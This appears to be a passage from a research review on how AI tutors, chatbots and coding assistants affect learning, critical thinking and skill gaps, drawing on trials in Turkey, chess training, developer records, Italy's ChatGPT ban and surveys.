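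Maths also suits this kind of software unusually well, because a program can mark an exercise instantly and choose the next one to match the student's level. A program would find it much harder to do this for an argument about rent control, where there may be several good answers and the student has to notice what is missing. Gains per hour from practising arguments with an AI could be larger or smaller than in maths, and could be split differently between stronger and weaker students.

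The Sierra Leone pattern comes from one district, and other large trials could help show how common it is. Google cites a study by De Simone and colleagues of an after-school programme in Nigeria as evidence that well-designed AI can support students effectively. Stanford SCALE's *Impact*, a catalogue of randomised studies of AI in education, includes a large trial in rural China by Ma and colleagues, published in December 2026. If researchers estimated the effect at each level of starting skill the same way in all these trials, and recorded each student's hours of practice, they could separate differences in how much students practised from differences in how much they learned far better than any single trial has.

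Unequal practice may matter more for critical thinking than for maths. Schools require nearly everyone to do maths several times a week, so even an optional tutor adds to practice that most students already get. Few adults have scheduled practice in weighing evidence or questioning their own conclusions. If mainly those who already reason well choose to practise with an AI, the gap could widen even if everyone learned equally fast, as in the first row of the table.

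## Experiments that vary the design of the AI or train its users

Most of the tutoring trials compared students who had an AI tutor with students who had none, so they don't show which features of a tutor matter. Other experiments kept the task the same and varied whether the AI gave answers or only hints, whether it responded to every request or only at set moments, or whether people were trained before using it. Nearly all of them report the average effect, but only some compare the effects on weaker and stronger people.

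### Hints or full answers

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two versions of a GPT-4 maths helper in classes at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints step by step and never the full solution.

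Without AI, students scored 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised this to 42% and GPT Tutor to 65%. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored about 27%, compared with about 32% for the other two groups. These estimates adjust for previous grades and other factors. In the simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, GPT Base lowered exam scores by 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.4.

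Bastani and colleagues also split students at the median of their previous year's grades. The table shows each version's effect on scores, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

| | Practice, lower half | Practice, upper half | Exam, lower half | Exam, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +17.8 | +10.1 | −4.2 | −6.8 |
| GPT Tutor | +38.0 | +34.3 | −1.4 | +0.5 |

GPT Base narrowed the assisted gap by a statistically significant 7.7 points. Without AI, the two halves would have been about 20 points apart, by a rough calculation from the published coefficients. On the unassisted exam, the gap narrowed by 2.6 points because the upper half lost more than the lower half, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The data are compatible with anything from a 7-point narrowing to a 2-point widening. GPT Tutor did not clearly change either gap.

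The paper also reports that both versions made practice scores less unequal according to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists normally use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index depends on the size of score differences relative to the average, so it would have fallen if every student had gained exactly 36 points from GPT Tutor, even though the gaps between students would have stayed the same.

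The two versions differed in more than the hints. Teachers had given GPT Tutor the solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer, so its mistakes might have caused the harm. If those mistakes had taught students wrong methods, students should have done worse on the exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of method and only a weak sign for arithmetic errors.

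Copying is a more likely explanation for the Turkish students' loss than the chatbot's errors. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer. If they had been checking its work, they should have caught arithmetic slips more easily than faulty methods, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount. In the fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues, the GPT-5 sidebar had the correct solutions and people who used it still did worse afterwards, so a more accurate chatbot would probably not have prevented the Turkish students' loss.

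The guardrails in GPT Tutor seem to have prevented the harm GPT Base caused, but students who used GPT Tutor did not score detectably higher on the exam than students without AI. Students misjudged these effects. GPT Tutor users rated their own exam performance higher than students without AI rated theirs, and GPT Base users did not think they had done worse. Students choosing between the two tools by how much they seemed to teach would have had little reason to avoid GPT Base.

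### Help on request or help at set moments

GPT Tutor still responded whenever a student asked. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested what happens when learners decide how much help to take. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half aged 18 or younger. They practised for 12 weeks against a chess program set to their level and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

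According to the researchers' website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, players in both of the two randomly assigned groups received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, but the alert didn't reveal the move. If they missed the opportunity, the program showed them the move and explained it. One group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

Players who had only the alerts improved by 64%, and players who also had the button improved by 30%. The difference remained when the researchers retested players some weeks after the training, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. Both groups improved more than chess students who had not taken part, though people who join a training programme may be keener than those who don't.

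*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that players with the button asked for help about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. They also played 24% fewer training games. Many knew that the button was bad for them. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would want in future, 40% chose no tips at all, the most popular answer.

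Motivated players, meaning those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, lost substantially less from having the button. Skill made no detectable difference, and strong players overused the button too. On this evidence, the button would widen the unassisted gap between more and less motivated players but leave the gap between stronger and weaker players about the same. The finding on skill is weak, however, because by Gelman's formula an experiment with 216 people can reliably detect only a difference in effects of about 0.76 SD or more. Testing each player several times would make smaller differences detectable.

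The researchers present the result as a warning about giving learners control over when they get help. But the button also revealed moves in advance, which the alerts never did. The loss may be due as much to seeing answers as to choosing when to see them. A third group, with a button that gave only hints, would separate the two effects.

Making people give up points for AI help limits its use less strictly than removing the help button. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* used this approach with logic puzzles. When people later worked on their own, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. This difference does not show that the help did harm, because people who need help are more likely to give up points for it.

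Poulidis and colleagues found that the damage came from asking for help with positions that were hard but manageable for that player. Asking about trivial or hopeless positions did little harm. This finding is less certain than the main result because players chose when to ask, but it suggests an aid could give answers freely on problems a person would learn little from anyway.

Some evidence suggests that choosing the right problems could matter as much as restricting help. In an experiment that the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes, all students had the same AI tutor, but some got their questions in an order personalised for them. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. Barshay notes that the participants, in Taiwan, had volunteered for a programming course and that many already knew how to code, so it is unclear whether students who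 are behind would gain as much. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) required some students to get three maths problems right in a row before moving on. The requirement alone did not improve scores on a later test, but combining it with AI help produced marginally significant gains.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to let people have the AI's answer but make them think first. Buçinca and colleagues introduced this idea to research on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They borrowed it from medicine, where checklists and similar tools interrupt a doctor's first impression. Their 199 online participants decided which ingredients to swap in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait, or click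 to see it. These obstacles reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, which few later researchers have done, and found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were already more likely to reject the AI's wrong answers when nothing made them think first. If both findings hold generally, obstacles of this kind reduce errors on average but widen the assisted gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. The effect on the gap between stronger and weaker reasoners is less clear, because people who enjoy thinking aren't necessarily good at it.

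Making students wait to use an AI tutor may reduce how much it helps them learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text before a test that paid for correct answers. Students who could question an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students who had only the text. Students who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the two tutor groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066), but the researchers had predicted that the students who had to wait would score higher.

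Students with free access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking anything, and asked more as they went along. Students who had to wait for the tutor sent a burst of questions as soon as it appeared. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the delay kept students from clearing up confusion when it arose.

They also conclude that the tutor worked best for students with less prior knowledge, which would narrow the unassisted gap. Students with low scores on a first test gained about 0.35 SD and the others about 0.18 SD, but the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance. The evidence that distractibility matters is stronger. Students who cared less about being bored gained 0.50 SD, while the rest gained almost nothing. The researchers call all these comparisons only suggestive. The comparisons also pool the two groups that had the tutor, so they can't show who gains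 or loses from having to read first.

The Berlin and chess results may differ because only the chess AI replaced the thinking that the task was supposed to exercise. A chess player could press a button for the best move, while a student who read the tutor's explanation of an economics text was still studying economics.

### Early or late, with enough time or too little

The value of thinking first also seems to depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 American adults to imagine they were on a city council deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had polluted the town's water. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants had seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and had to write an essay explaining their decision.

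This task comes from a test designed to measure critical thinking. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. The researchers randomly assigned people either 10 or 30 minutes, and access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The table shows average essay scores.

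| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than people who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant, so these results don't establish that early AI harmed the essays. There is much stronger evidence that the value of early AI depends on the time available (p < 0.001). An extra 20 minutes raised scores by 3 points for people without the chatbot but by only 0.7 for people who had it from the start.

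Having AI from the start also seems to have left people knowing less about the documents. Among those with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout later recalled the main point of about two documents, compared with three for people who never had it. They were also worse at judging which sources were trustworthy (34% correct, compared with 44%). Few people copied the chatbot's text. Most used it to summarise or clarify the documents, but they then went back to the documents less often while writing.

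Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 had at first argued only against the settlement, then added arguments in favour that the chatbot had also given. This is some of the best evidence that AI can make people's reasoning more balanced, at least in the essay they hand in.

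Zhi and colleagues do not compare weaker and stronger participants, and with about 50 people in each of eight groups, such a comparison would have been very imprecise. But their results suggest how a deadline might affect the gap. People took about 20 minutes on average in a pilot with no time limit, so a 20-minute limit would leave slower readers short of time and give faster ones enough. Early access to AI might help the slower readers and hold back the faster ones, which would narrow the gap in AI-assisted work partly by making the best essays worse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

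Zhi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which AI explanations helped people learn maths most when they had first tried the problems themselves. This and the Berlin result suggest that requiring people to make an early attempt is worthwhile when they have a problem to solve and time to solve it, but less so when they are trying to understand a text.

### Advice on how to use the AI

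A university can change how students use an AI without changing the AI itself. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two experiments with about 300 econometrics students at a selective university in Chile. All the students could use a chatbot that Gallegos had loaded with course materials. Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third got emails encouraging them to use it. The share who said they had used it rose by 11 percentage points, but their grades hardly changed.

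Before the final exam, a new randomly chosen half of the students got three emails about using the chatbot as a tutor. The emails suggested asking for step-by-step reasoning, generating practice questions and checking the answers. Use again rose by 11 points, but this time exam grades also rose, by 0.22 SD. Among the business students, whose exam had two parts, scores rose on the open questions, which required structured reasoning, but did not change detectably on the multiple-choice questions.

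Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than getting students to use the AI. The final exam result is evidence that guidance helps. The contrast with the midterm is weaker evidence, because the midterm estimate is imprecise and the difference between the two effects could easily be chance. Students may also have paid more attention to advice before the final because it counted for more.

The main results do not compare students with higher and lower previous grades. Students near the pass mark may have gained more than the rest, although the estimate is too uncertain to confirm this. The pass rate rose by about 13 percentage points, from 65%, but would have risen by about 8 points if every student's grade had risen by 0.22 SD.

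### Training in causal reasoning

Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) tested in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs* whether teaching people to reason is still worthwhile when they have AI. They divided 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan, by class, into four groups. One group got ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Another played a short game that taught causal reasoning, which here meant setting out a chain of causes and effects, explaining why each link should hold and stating when it would fail. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words advising the university shop on how to attract more former students.

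ChatGPT raised the scores graders gave by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 in the group with neither ChatGPT nor training. Some of this gain came from clearer logic and more ideas, but a good part remained after the researchers adjusted for these and for writing style. The training did not raise scores, but students who received it more often explained why an idea would work, by about 0.55 SD, and said what would show it to be wrong, by about 0.85 SD. Their ideas were also more varied, whether or not they had ChatGPT.

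The grading may explain why the training did not raise scores. Graders judged how well each answer would make former students aware of the shop and get them to use it. Answers that explained mechanisms or stated when an idea would fail tended to score lower, and so did unusual ideas. A student could therefore have reasoned more carefully without scoring higher.

The evidence that training changed students' reasoning is weaker than the size of the effects suggests. The researchers explicitly asked trained students to use what they had just learned, so the answers may only show that students followed an instruction a few minutes later, not that they would reason this way unprompted. The experiment also had only 13 classes, so each combination of degree programme and treatment usually consisted of a single class. Differences between classes could explain some of the smaller effects, but hardly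 a gain of 0.86 points.

Two of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a third contributed while employed there, and a fourth was a paid contractor. The team registered its plan before collecting data, which limited its freedom to pick favourable results. But OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the paper, stating that students were not simply handing their assignments over to ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace how students arrived at their answers, and they cannot tell whether students learned anything or merely obtained better text.

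Students did not take a test without AI afterwards, and the main results do not compare weaker and stronger students. But ChatGPT did make students' answers to a marketing problem more like those of three experts, which narrowed the gap between novices' and experts' answers. GPT-4o's knowledge covered this kind of problem well.

### People who avoid demanding designs

People may not want to use designs that make them work harder. Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the most effective designs, and students in a course at Tsinghua University preferred direct answers. In Turkey, students could not switch to a chatbot that gave answers, because their laptops opened only the assigned helper and staff watched the room. At home, they could have opened ChatGPT in another window.

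If weaker students are more likely to switch, a good design can widen the unassisted gap even when it works equally well for everyone who uses it. Suppose an aid that gives only hints raises a person's later test score by b, and an ordinary chatbot lowers it by c. A share s of stronger students and a share w of weaker students stay with the hints, and the rest switch to the ordinary chatbot. Then:

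increase in the unassisted gap = (b + c)(s − w)

If b is 0.2 SD and c is 0.1 SD, and 80% of stronger students and 40% of weaker ones stay, stronger students gain 0.14 SD on average and weaker students gain 0.02 SD. The gap therefore grows by 0.12 SD, even though both groups do better than they would if everyone used the ordinary chatbot. An experiment that doesn't let people switch designs can measure b and c but not who would leave.

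There is little direct evidence about who would. The Tsinghua observation does not establish that weaker students were the ones who wanted direct answers. People also do not always dislike limits. Compared with students who had no AI, Turkish students who had used GPT Tutor said they would give up about 3.7 more minutes of exam time to have AI help, and those who had used GPT Base said they would give up 2.2 more. By the fourth session, GPT Tutor users' most common first message about a problem was an attempt at an answer. Many of the chess players wanted someone to take the tips away. Glessmer reads this as a wish to be spared a temptation they could not resist, which suggests that people might accept limits if they could choose them in advance.

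Some researchers have tried demanding AI tools with the people most likely to give up on them. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged students that never gives answers and focuses on strategy and reflection. It concludes that AI used this way can help students manage their own learning. But the mentor was part of a structured programme, which may keep some students using a tool they would abandon at home.

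### What is known about each design

The table covers the main designs in these experiments and two from earlier trials (concept maps for novices and teacher-led sessions). A blank cell means the main results include no usable comparison of weaker and stronger people. The last column rates only the evidence about gaps, which is often much weaker than the evidence about averages.

| Design choice | Study | Assisted gap | Unassisted gap | Evidence about gaps |
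|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot during practice | Bastani and colleagues | Narrower | No clear change | Moderate for the assisted gap, weak for the unassisted gap |
| Hints only, with solutions supplied to the AI | Bastani and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change | Weak |
| Button that reveals the answer | Poulidis and colleagues | | No clear change by skill, wider by motivation | Weak |
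| Obstacles before the AI's advice | Buçinca and colleagues | Wider by enjoyment of thinking, unknown by skill | | Weak |
| Compulsory reading before AI access | Fischer and colleagues | | | None |
| AI at the start or the end of a task | Zhi and colleagues | | | None |
| Emails on using AI as a tutor | Gallegos | | Possibly narrower, judging by pass rates | Very weak |
| Training in causal reasoning | Asirvatham and colleagues | | | None |
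| Concept map for novices | Anand and Idan | | Possibly narrower among beginners | Very weak |
| Teacher-led sessions with guiding questions | Google | | Wider | Moderate, from one trial |

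## Records of everyday use and surveys

In nearly all the experiments, researchers chose who got the AI and what task they used it for. In everyday life, people decide when to ask an AI, what to ask and how much of the work to do themselves. Records of these choices cover far more people than most experiments, sometimes over several years. But heavy AI users differ from other people in ways that affect how well they do.

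Suppose keen chess players have an AI review 20 of their games in a year and improve by 3 points, while casual players have it review 2 games and improve by 1. If the keen players also practised more, that practice may explain their entire 2 points of extra improvement, even though they had 18 more games reviewed.

### Chess players who choose when to get feedback

The chess website lichess.org lets players run a finished game through Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which rates each move and shows better ones. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,251 players who had free access to this feature. The site shows whether a game was analysed but not by whom, so they used only games against computer opponents, where the human player almost certainly requested the analysis. They followed each player for up to 50 such games and scored the accuracy of their moves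 from 0 to 100. Players had no help from Stockfish during a game, so the results concern the unassisted gap.

Players analysed about 21% of the games they won and 11% of the games they lost. More skilled players were more likely to analyse their losses. The odds were about 23% higher for a player one standard deviation more skilled, which would raise the chance from 11% to about 13%. Skill made almost no difference to whether players analysed their wins.

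Players also seemed to learn more from feedback on losses than on wins, but in Riedl and Bogert's revised paper this difference disappears once they correct for who asks for feedback and when. Before the correction, later accuracy was 0.05 points higher for each loss a player had analysed and 0.05 points lower for each win. Ten analysed losses would add half a point, or about 0.08 SD. The difference makes some sense, because a lost game usually contains more mistakes to learn from, and Riedl and Bogert suggest that people often replay their wins for pleasure. Their earlier abstract, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, presented it as an effect of the feedback itself.

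### Separating feedback from motivation

Riedl and Bogert compared each player's games with the same player's other games, which controls for anything that stays constant, such as talent, but not for motivation that comes and goes. Someone who gets serious about chess for a month may analyse more games and also study more.

To deal with this, they used a two-step method called a control function. First, they predicted whether a player would analyse a game from two things that should affect use of the feature but not the quality of play. One was whether the player had ever used the feature before, since people can't use something they don't know about. The other was how many games everyone else analysed that day, which falls when the feature is down. The difference between a player's actual and predicted use, r, then reflects everything else that led the player to use the feature, including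 motivation. In the second step, they added r to the analysis of performance:

accuracy = b × (past feedback) + d × r + other factors

If motivated players both ask for more feedback and improve faster, d captures that link and b measures the effect of the feedback itself. Riedl and Bogert found that d was clearly different from zero, while b was zero for feedback on losses, on wins and overall. They conclude that the players who improved would have improved just as much without the AI.

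The correction is only as reliable as the two predictors, and the first is doubtful. Players often discover the analysis feature by exploring the site, which is a sign of growing interest in chess. Riedl and Bogert adjust for time on the site and games played, but two players with the same number of games can differ in how seriously they play. Another corrected estimate of theirs, for the effect of losing on the decision to ask for feedback, is 0.14 with a standard error of 1.27, and it turns slightly negative when they add one more term to the model. The zero effect is therefore better evidence that selection matters than that feedback is useless.

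They did not apply this correction to their finding about the skill gap. They estimate that each analysed game raised accuracy by 0.037 points among the more skilled half of players and 0.021 points among the less skilled half. The difference is statistically clear but tiny. The average player analysed 1.2 games, which would widen the gap by about 0.02 points on a scale with an SD of 6.5. Even 49 analysed games, the most by any player, would widen it by only 0.8 points, or 0.12 SD.

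Riedl and Bogert argue that AI widens the skill gap because stronger players use it more often and more productively. They add that the correlation between skill and AI use is what matters for the population, whether or not one causes the other. That is reasonable for predicting who will be ahead. But if AI feedback has no effect of its own, the stronger players would have pulled ahead without it, and removing it would not narrow the gap. They acknowledge that they do not know whether motivated players would have found another way to learn.

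### How far a chess engine resembles a chatbot

The chess engine Stockfish plays far better than any human. Riedl and Bogert calculate that Magnus Carlsen at his peak could expect to win about 12 games in 1,000 against it. Players know how strong it is, so they have little reason to question its advice. Chatbot users often do have reason to question the advice they get, and people who are good at spotting errors have an advantage with a chatbot that they would not have with Stockfish.

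Stockfish reviews a game only after the player has done all the thinking, so the closest use of a chatbot is to ask it to criticize an essay one has already written. Someone who asks the chatbot to write the essay loses the practice that the chess players still got. Stockfish also shows a better move without explaining in words why it is better, so a weak player may not learn much from it. A chatbot can keep explaining until the user understands, which might help weaker people more.

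Chess is easier to study over long periods than chatbots are. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on the randomised chess training experiment, told Knowledge at Wharton that the difficulty with chatbots is that the models keep changing. Both chess studies suggest that motivation affects what people gain from using AI, but only Riedl and Bogert found a difference by skill.

### Software developers

Software development better shows what happens when people can hand work over, because chatbots and similar tools can write a programmer's code outright. Daniotti et al. (2026) examined more than 30 million contributions to open-source projects by 160,097 developers in six countries. They trained a program to recognise functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) that AI had written. Given one function by a human and one by an AI, the program would rate the AI's function as more likely to be AI-written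 96% of the time.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Newcomers to GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers. In the 2025 draft *Who is using AI to code?*, the researchers expected this difference to narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior developers, other things being equal.

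For the published version, Daniotti et al. estimated the gains separately for junior and senior developers. Moving from no AI to 29% AI-written code was associated with 6.2% more contributions per quarter among senior developers and no statistically significant change among early-career ones. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti said in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

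That is a little too strong, because an effect that is not statistically significant may still be above zero. The program's mistakes in detecting AI code also push the estimates towards zero. If beginners write fewer functions in a quarter, their share of AI code is harder to measure, which would push their estimate down further. The estimates compare busy and quiet periods in the same person's work, so they can also mislead if senior developers turn to AI when they start big projects.

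Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot mistakes in it. This fits the experiments in which people with higher fluid intelligence caught more of the AI's errors, but the code records do not directly measure checking. They also do not measure quality, so a beginner who used AI to write better contributions, but no more of them, would appear to have gained nothing.

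In *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, Ye (2025) used the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to study developers on open-source projects run by American public companies. Senior developers became more productive at coding, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye argues that juniors moved into creative work because good code had become weaker evidence of their ability. Whether the gap between seniors and juniors using AI widened therefore depends on whether it is measured by coding productivity or by the value of their projects.

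The results also conflict with the randomised trials at companies, where less experienced developers gained more from an AI coding assistant. Those trials are better evidence of the assistant's effects, but the open-source records cover a wider range of tools and show what happened when developers used them as they liked.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A sudden ban comes closer to an experiment, because it takes the AI away from people who did not choose to stop. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after. They compared the change in Italy with that in the other three countries.

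Developers counted as experienced if they had opened their GitHub account before 2017. The table shows how the ban changed developers' chance of producing any output on a given day, the share of their proposed changes that project owners accepted, and their chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request). The figures are in percentage points, with the average level in brackets.

| | Less experienced | More experienced |
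|---|---|---|
| Produced any output | +1.9 (23.4) | −0.8 (22.9) |
| Proposed changes accepted | +1.2 (2.6) | −0.3 (4.7) |
| Closed an issue | −0.2 (0.9) | −0.8 (2.0) |

During the ban on ChatGPT, less experienced developers did more and better work, which implies that the tool had been hindering them. More experienced developers closed fewer issues, so it may have been saving them time on routine work. If so, ChatGPT had been widening the performance gap between the two groups, and the ban narrowed it.

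The evidence is strongest for the quality of the work. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between the two groups is statistically significant for accepted changes (p ≈ 0.02) and borderline for output (p ≈ 0.07), but could easily be due to chance for closed issues (p ≈ 0.18). Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern when they pretended the ban had happened the weekend before or the previous spring.

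ChatGPT could plausibly have hurt beginners by giving them bad advice. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners would presumably overlook more. But Kreitmeir and Raschky could not see who had been using ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that the tool, which had been released only four months earlier, might also have been a distraction.

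Some Italians got around the ban with software that hides a user's location, and Copilot remained available. Both would normally make the measured effect too small, and they would also explain why the gains for beginners peaked after two days and then shrank. The whole result is based on four days before Easter and on a version of ChatGPT that made far more coding errors than the models of late 2026. By contrast, customer-support agents kept some of their extra speed when their AI assistant went down, perhaps because replies to one company's recurring problems are easier to get right and to remember than solutions to new programming problems.

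### Who uses AI, and how

AI can help only the people who use it, and use varies by education, income, age and country. Riedl and Bogert cite a 2025 United Nations report in which people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to adopt AI, and Contractor and Reyes cite OpenAI figures in which college-aged adults were ChatGPT's most active users. Daniotti et al. estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23–24% in Germany and France, and about 20% in India, with lower shares in China and Russia.

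The Argentine experiment makes it possible to estimate how unequal adoption would have to be to cancel out the narrowing that equal access produced. Offering people the AI raised scores by 1.24 SD among less educated participants and by 0.83 SD among more educated ones. If a share L of less educated people and a share M of more educated people have AI, and they gain as much as the participants did, then:

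gap in average scores = 0.55 + 0.83M − 1.24L

| Less educated people with AI | More educated people with AI | Gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.43 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

AI widens the gap only if more educated people are about one and a half times as likely to use it. A modest difference in adoption would slow the narrowing on this kind of task but not reverse it. On tasks where more skilled people also gain more from each use, even a small difference in adoption would widen the gap further.

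In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. An AI model sorted the conversations so that the researchers never saw individual ones. In 72% the person led and the AI assisted, and in 18% the AI did the task largely by itself. People used the AI's output unchanged in about 21% of conversations on trivial matters and 13% of those with the highest stakes. The AI did some teaching in 67% of the conversations that involved learning or understanding something, which is about 47% of the total.

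On this evidence, most people do not simply copy, but an explanation from the AI does not prove that the person learned anything. The sorting may also be less accurate than it seems. Shao and colleagues tested each category on 10 conversations. The AI model at first agreed with human judges 56% of the time, and the researchers revised its instructions until it agreed with the judges on all 10. This does not show how well the model would do on new conversations.

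Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries but did not measure individual users' skill. In countries whose governments were better prepared for AI, according to a published index, people more often asked the AI to help them understand something (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used its output directly (−0.46). The AI taught about equally often in all the countries. If asking for explanations builds more skill than copying, these differences in use could widen gaps between countries.

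The first correlation is based on only 19 countries, so its true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Claude users in a country where few people use AI may also be an unusual group, perhaps professionals who mostly need documents written. Experiments on individuals support the pattern weakly, since less educated Argentines were only somewhat more likely to paste in the AI's whole answer.

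### Surveys of thinking habits

Surveys measure critical thinking more directly than usage records do. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people of varied ages and education levels. Those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking, and a statistical analysis linked the two through cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to an outside aid. Younger people depended on AI more and scored lower, while more educated people scored higher regardless of how much AI they used. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), the critical thinking measures combined self-ratings with performance tests.

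In *Correction*, Gerlich (2025) later replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that his conclusions were unaffected. In the new table, education accounts for about 86% of the variation in how much people engage in "deep thinking activities", while occupation accounts for about 3%. Both figures are surprising, because survey answers hardly ever follow education that closely and occupation usually correlates with education. Until someone explains them, the study deserves less weight than its sample size suggests.

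Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students rated how much they trusted AI, how routinely they used it, and how much they reflected on their work, wanted to understand it and questioned evidence. Those who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less of all three habits. The link was stronger among students who were confident with computers, enjoyed technology for its own sake or were comfortable taking risks, and experience with AI did not weaken it.

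Choudhuri and colleagues also describe a survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University of 319 people who use AI for knowledge work. Those with more confidence in AI did less critical thinking during tasks. That could be a mistake or a sensible way to save effort, since people may trust AI most on the tasks it does best, where checking its answers adds little.

None of these surveys can show whether AI weakens people's thinking or whether weaker or less willing thinkers rely on AI more. Suppose half of a population enjoys thinking hard and would score 70 on a test, and the other half would score 50. If 30% of the first half and 70% of the second become heavy AI users, the heavy users will average 56 and everyone else 64, even if AI changes nobody's score.

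A more elaborate statistical model does not establish the direction of cause and effect. Choudhuri and colleagues modeled trust as affecting use, and use as affecting thinking habits. But the survey measured all three at the same time, so a model with the effects reversed could fit the answers just as well. To determine the direction, researchers would need to measure people's thinking before they started using AI and again later, or assign AI use at random.

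Students' descriptions of how carefully they think are also weak evidence of how well they think. Among American students, the disposition to think critically correlates only weakly with tested skill. Reflective students may judge themselves more harshly, and students who have stopped checking may not notice that they have. The Turkish students who learned less with an ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse.

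For the same reason, the finding about computer confidence doesn't clearly show whether gaps will widen or narrow. Students who are confident with computers can still be poor at weighing evidence. If they do tend to be the stronger thinkers, and AI does make them disengage, the gap in unassisted skill would narrow because the strongest were getting worse.

The surveys agree with the experiments in some respects. People who trusted AI more also accepted more of its planted errors, and adults who had just used GPT-5 gave up more easily on reading questions once they no longer had it. But the students at Middlebury and the people who practised cover letters with AI did better afterwards, so using AI does not always weaken thinking.

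### Why everyday use might favour stronger people

Riedl and Bogert think experiments make AI look more equalising than it is, partly because they pay people to try. In the early ChatGPT writing experiment, professionals got $10 for taking part and could earn up to $14 more for good work. Few jobs reward each task so directly. If pay makes everyone work hard with the AI, an experiment won't show differences in motivation that matter when people aren't paid to try.

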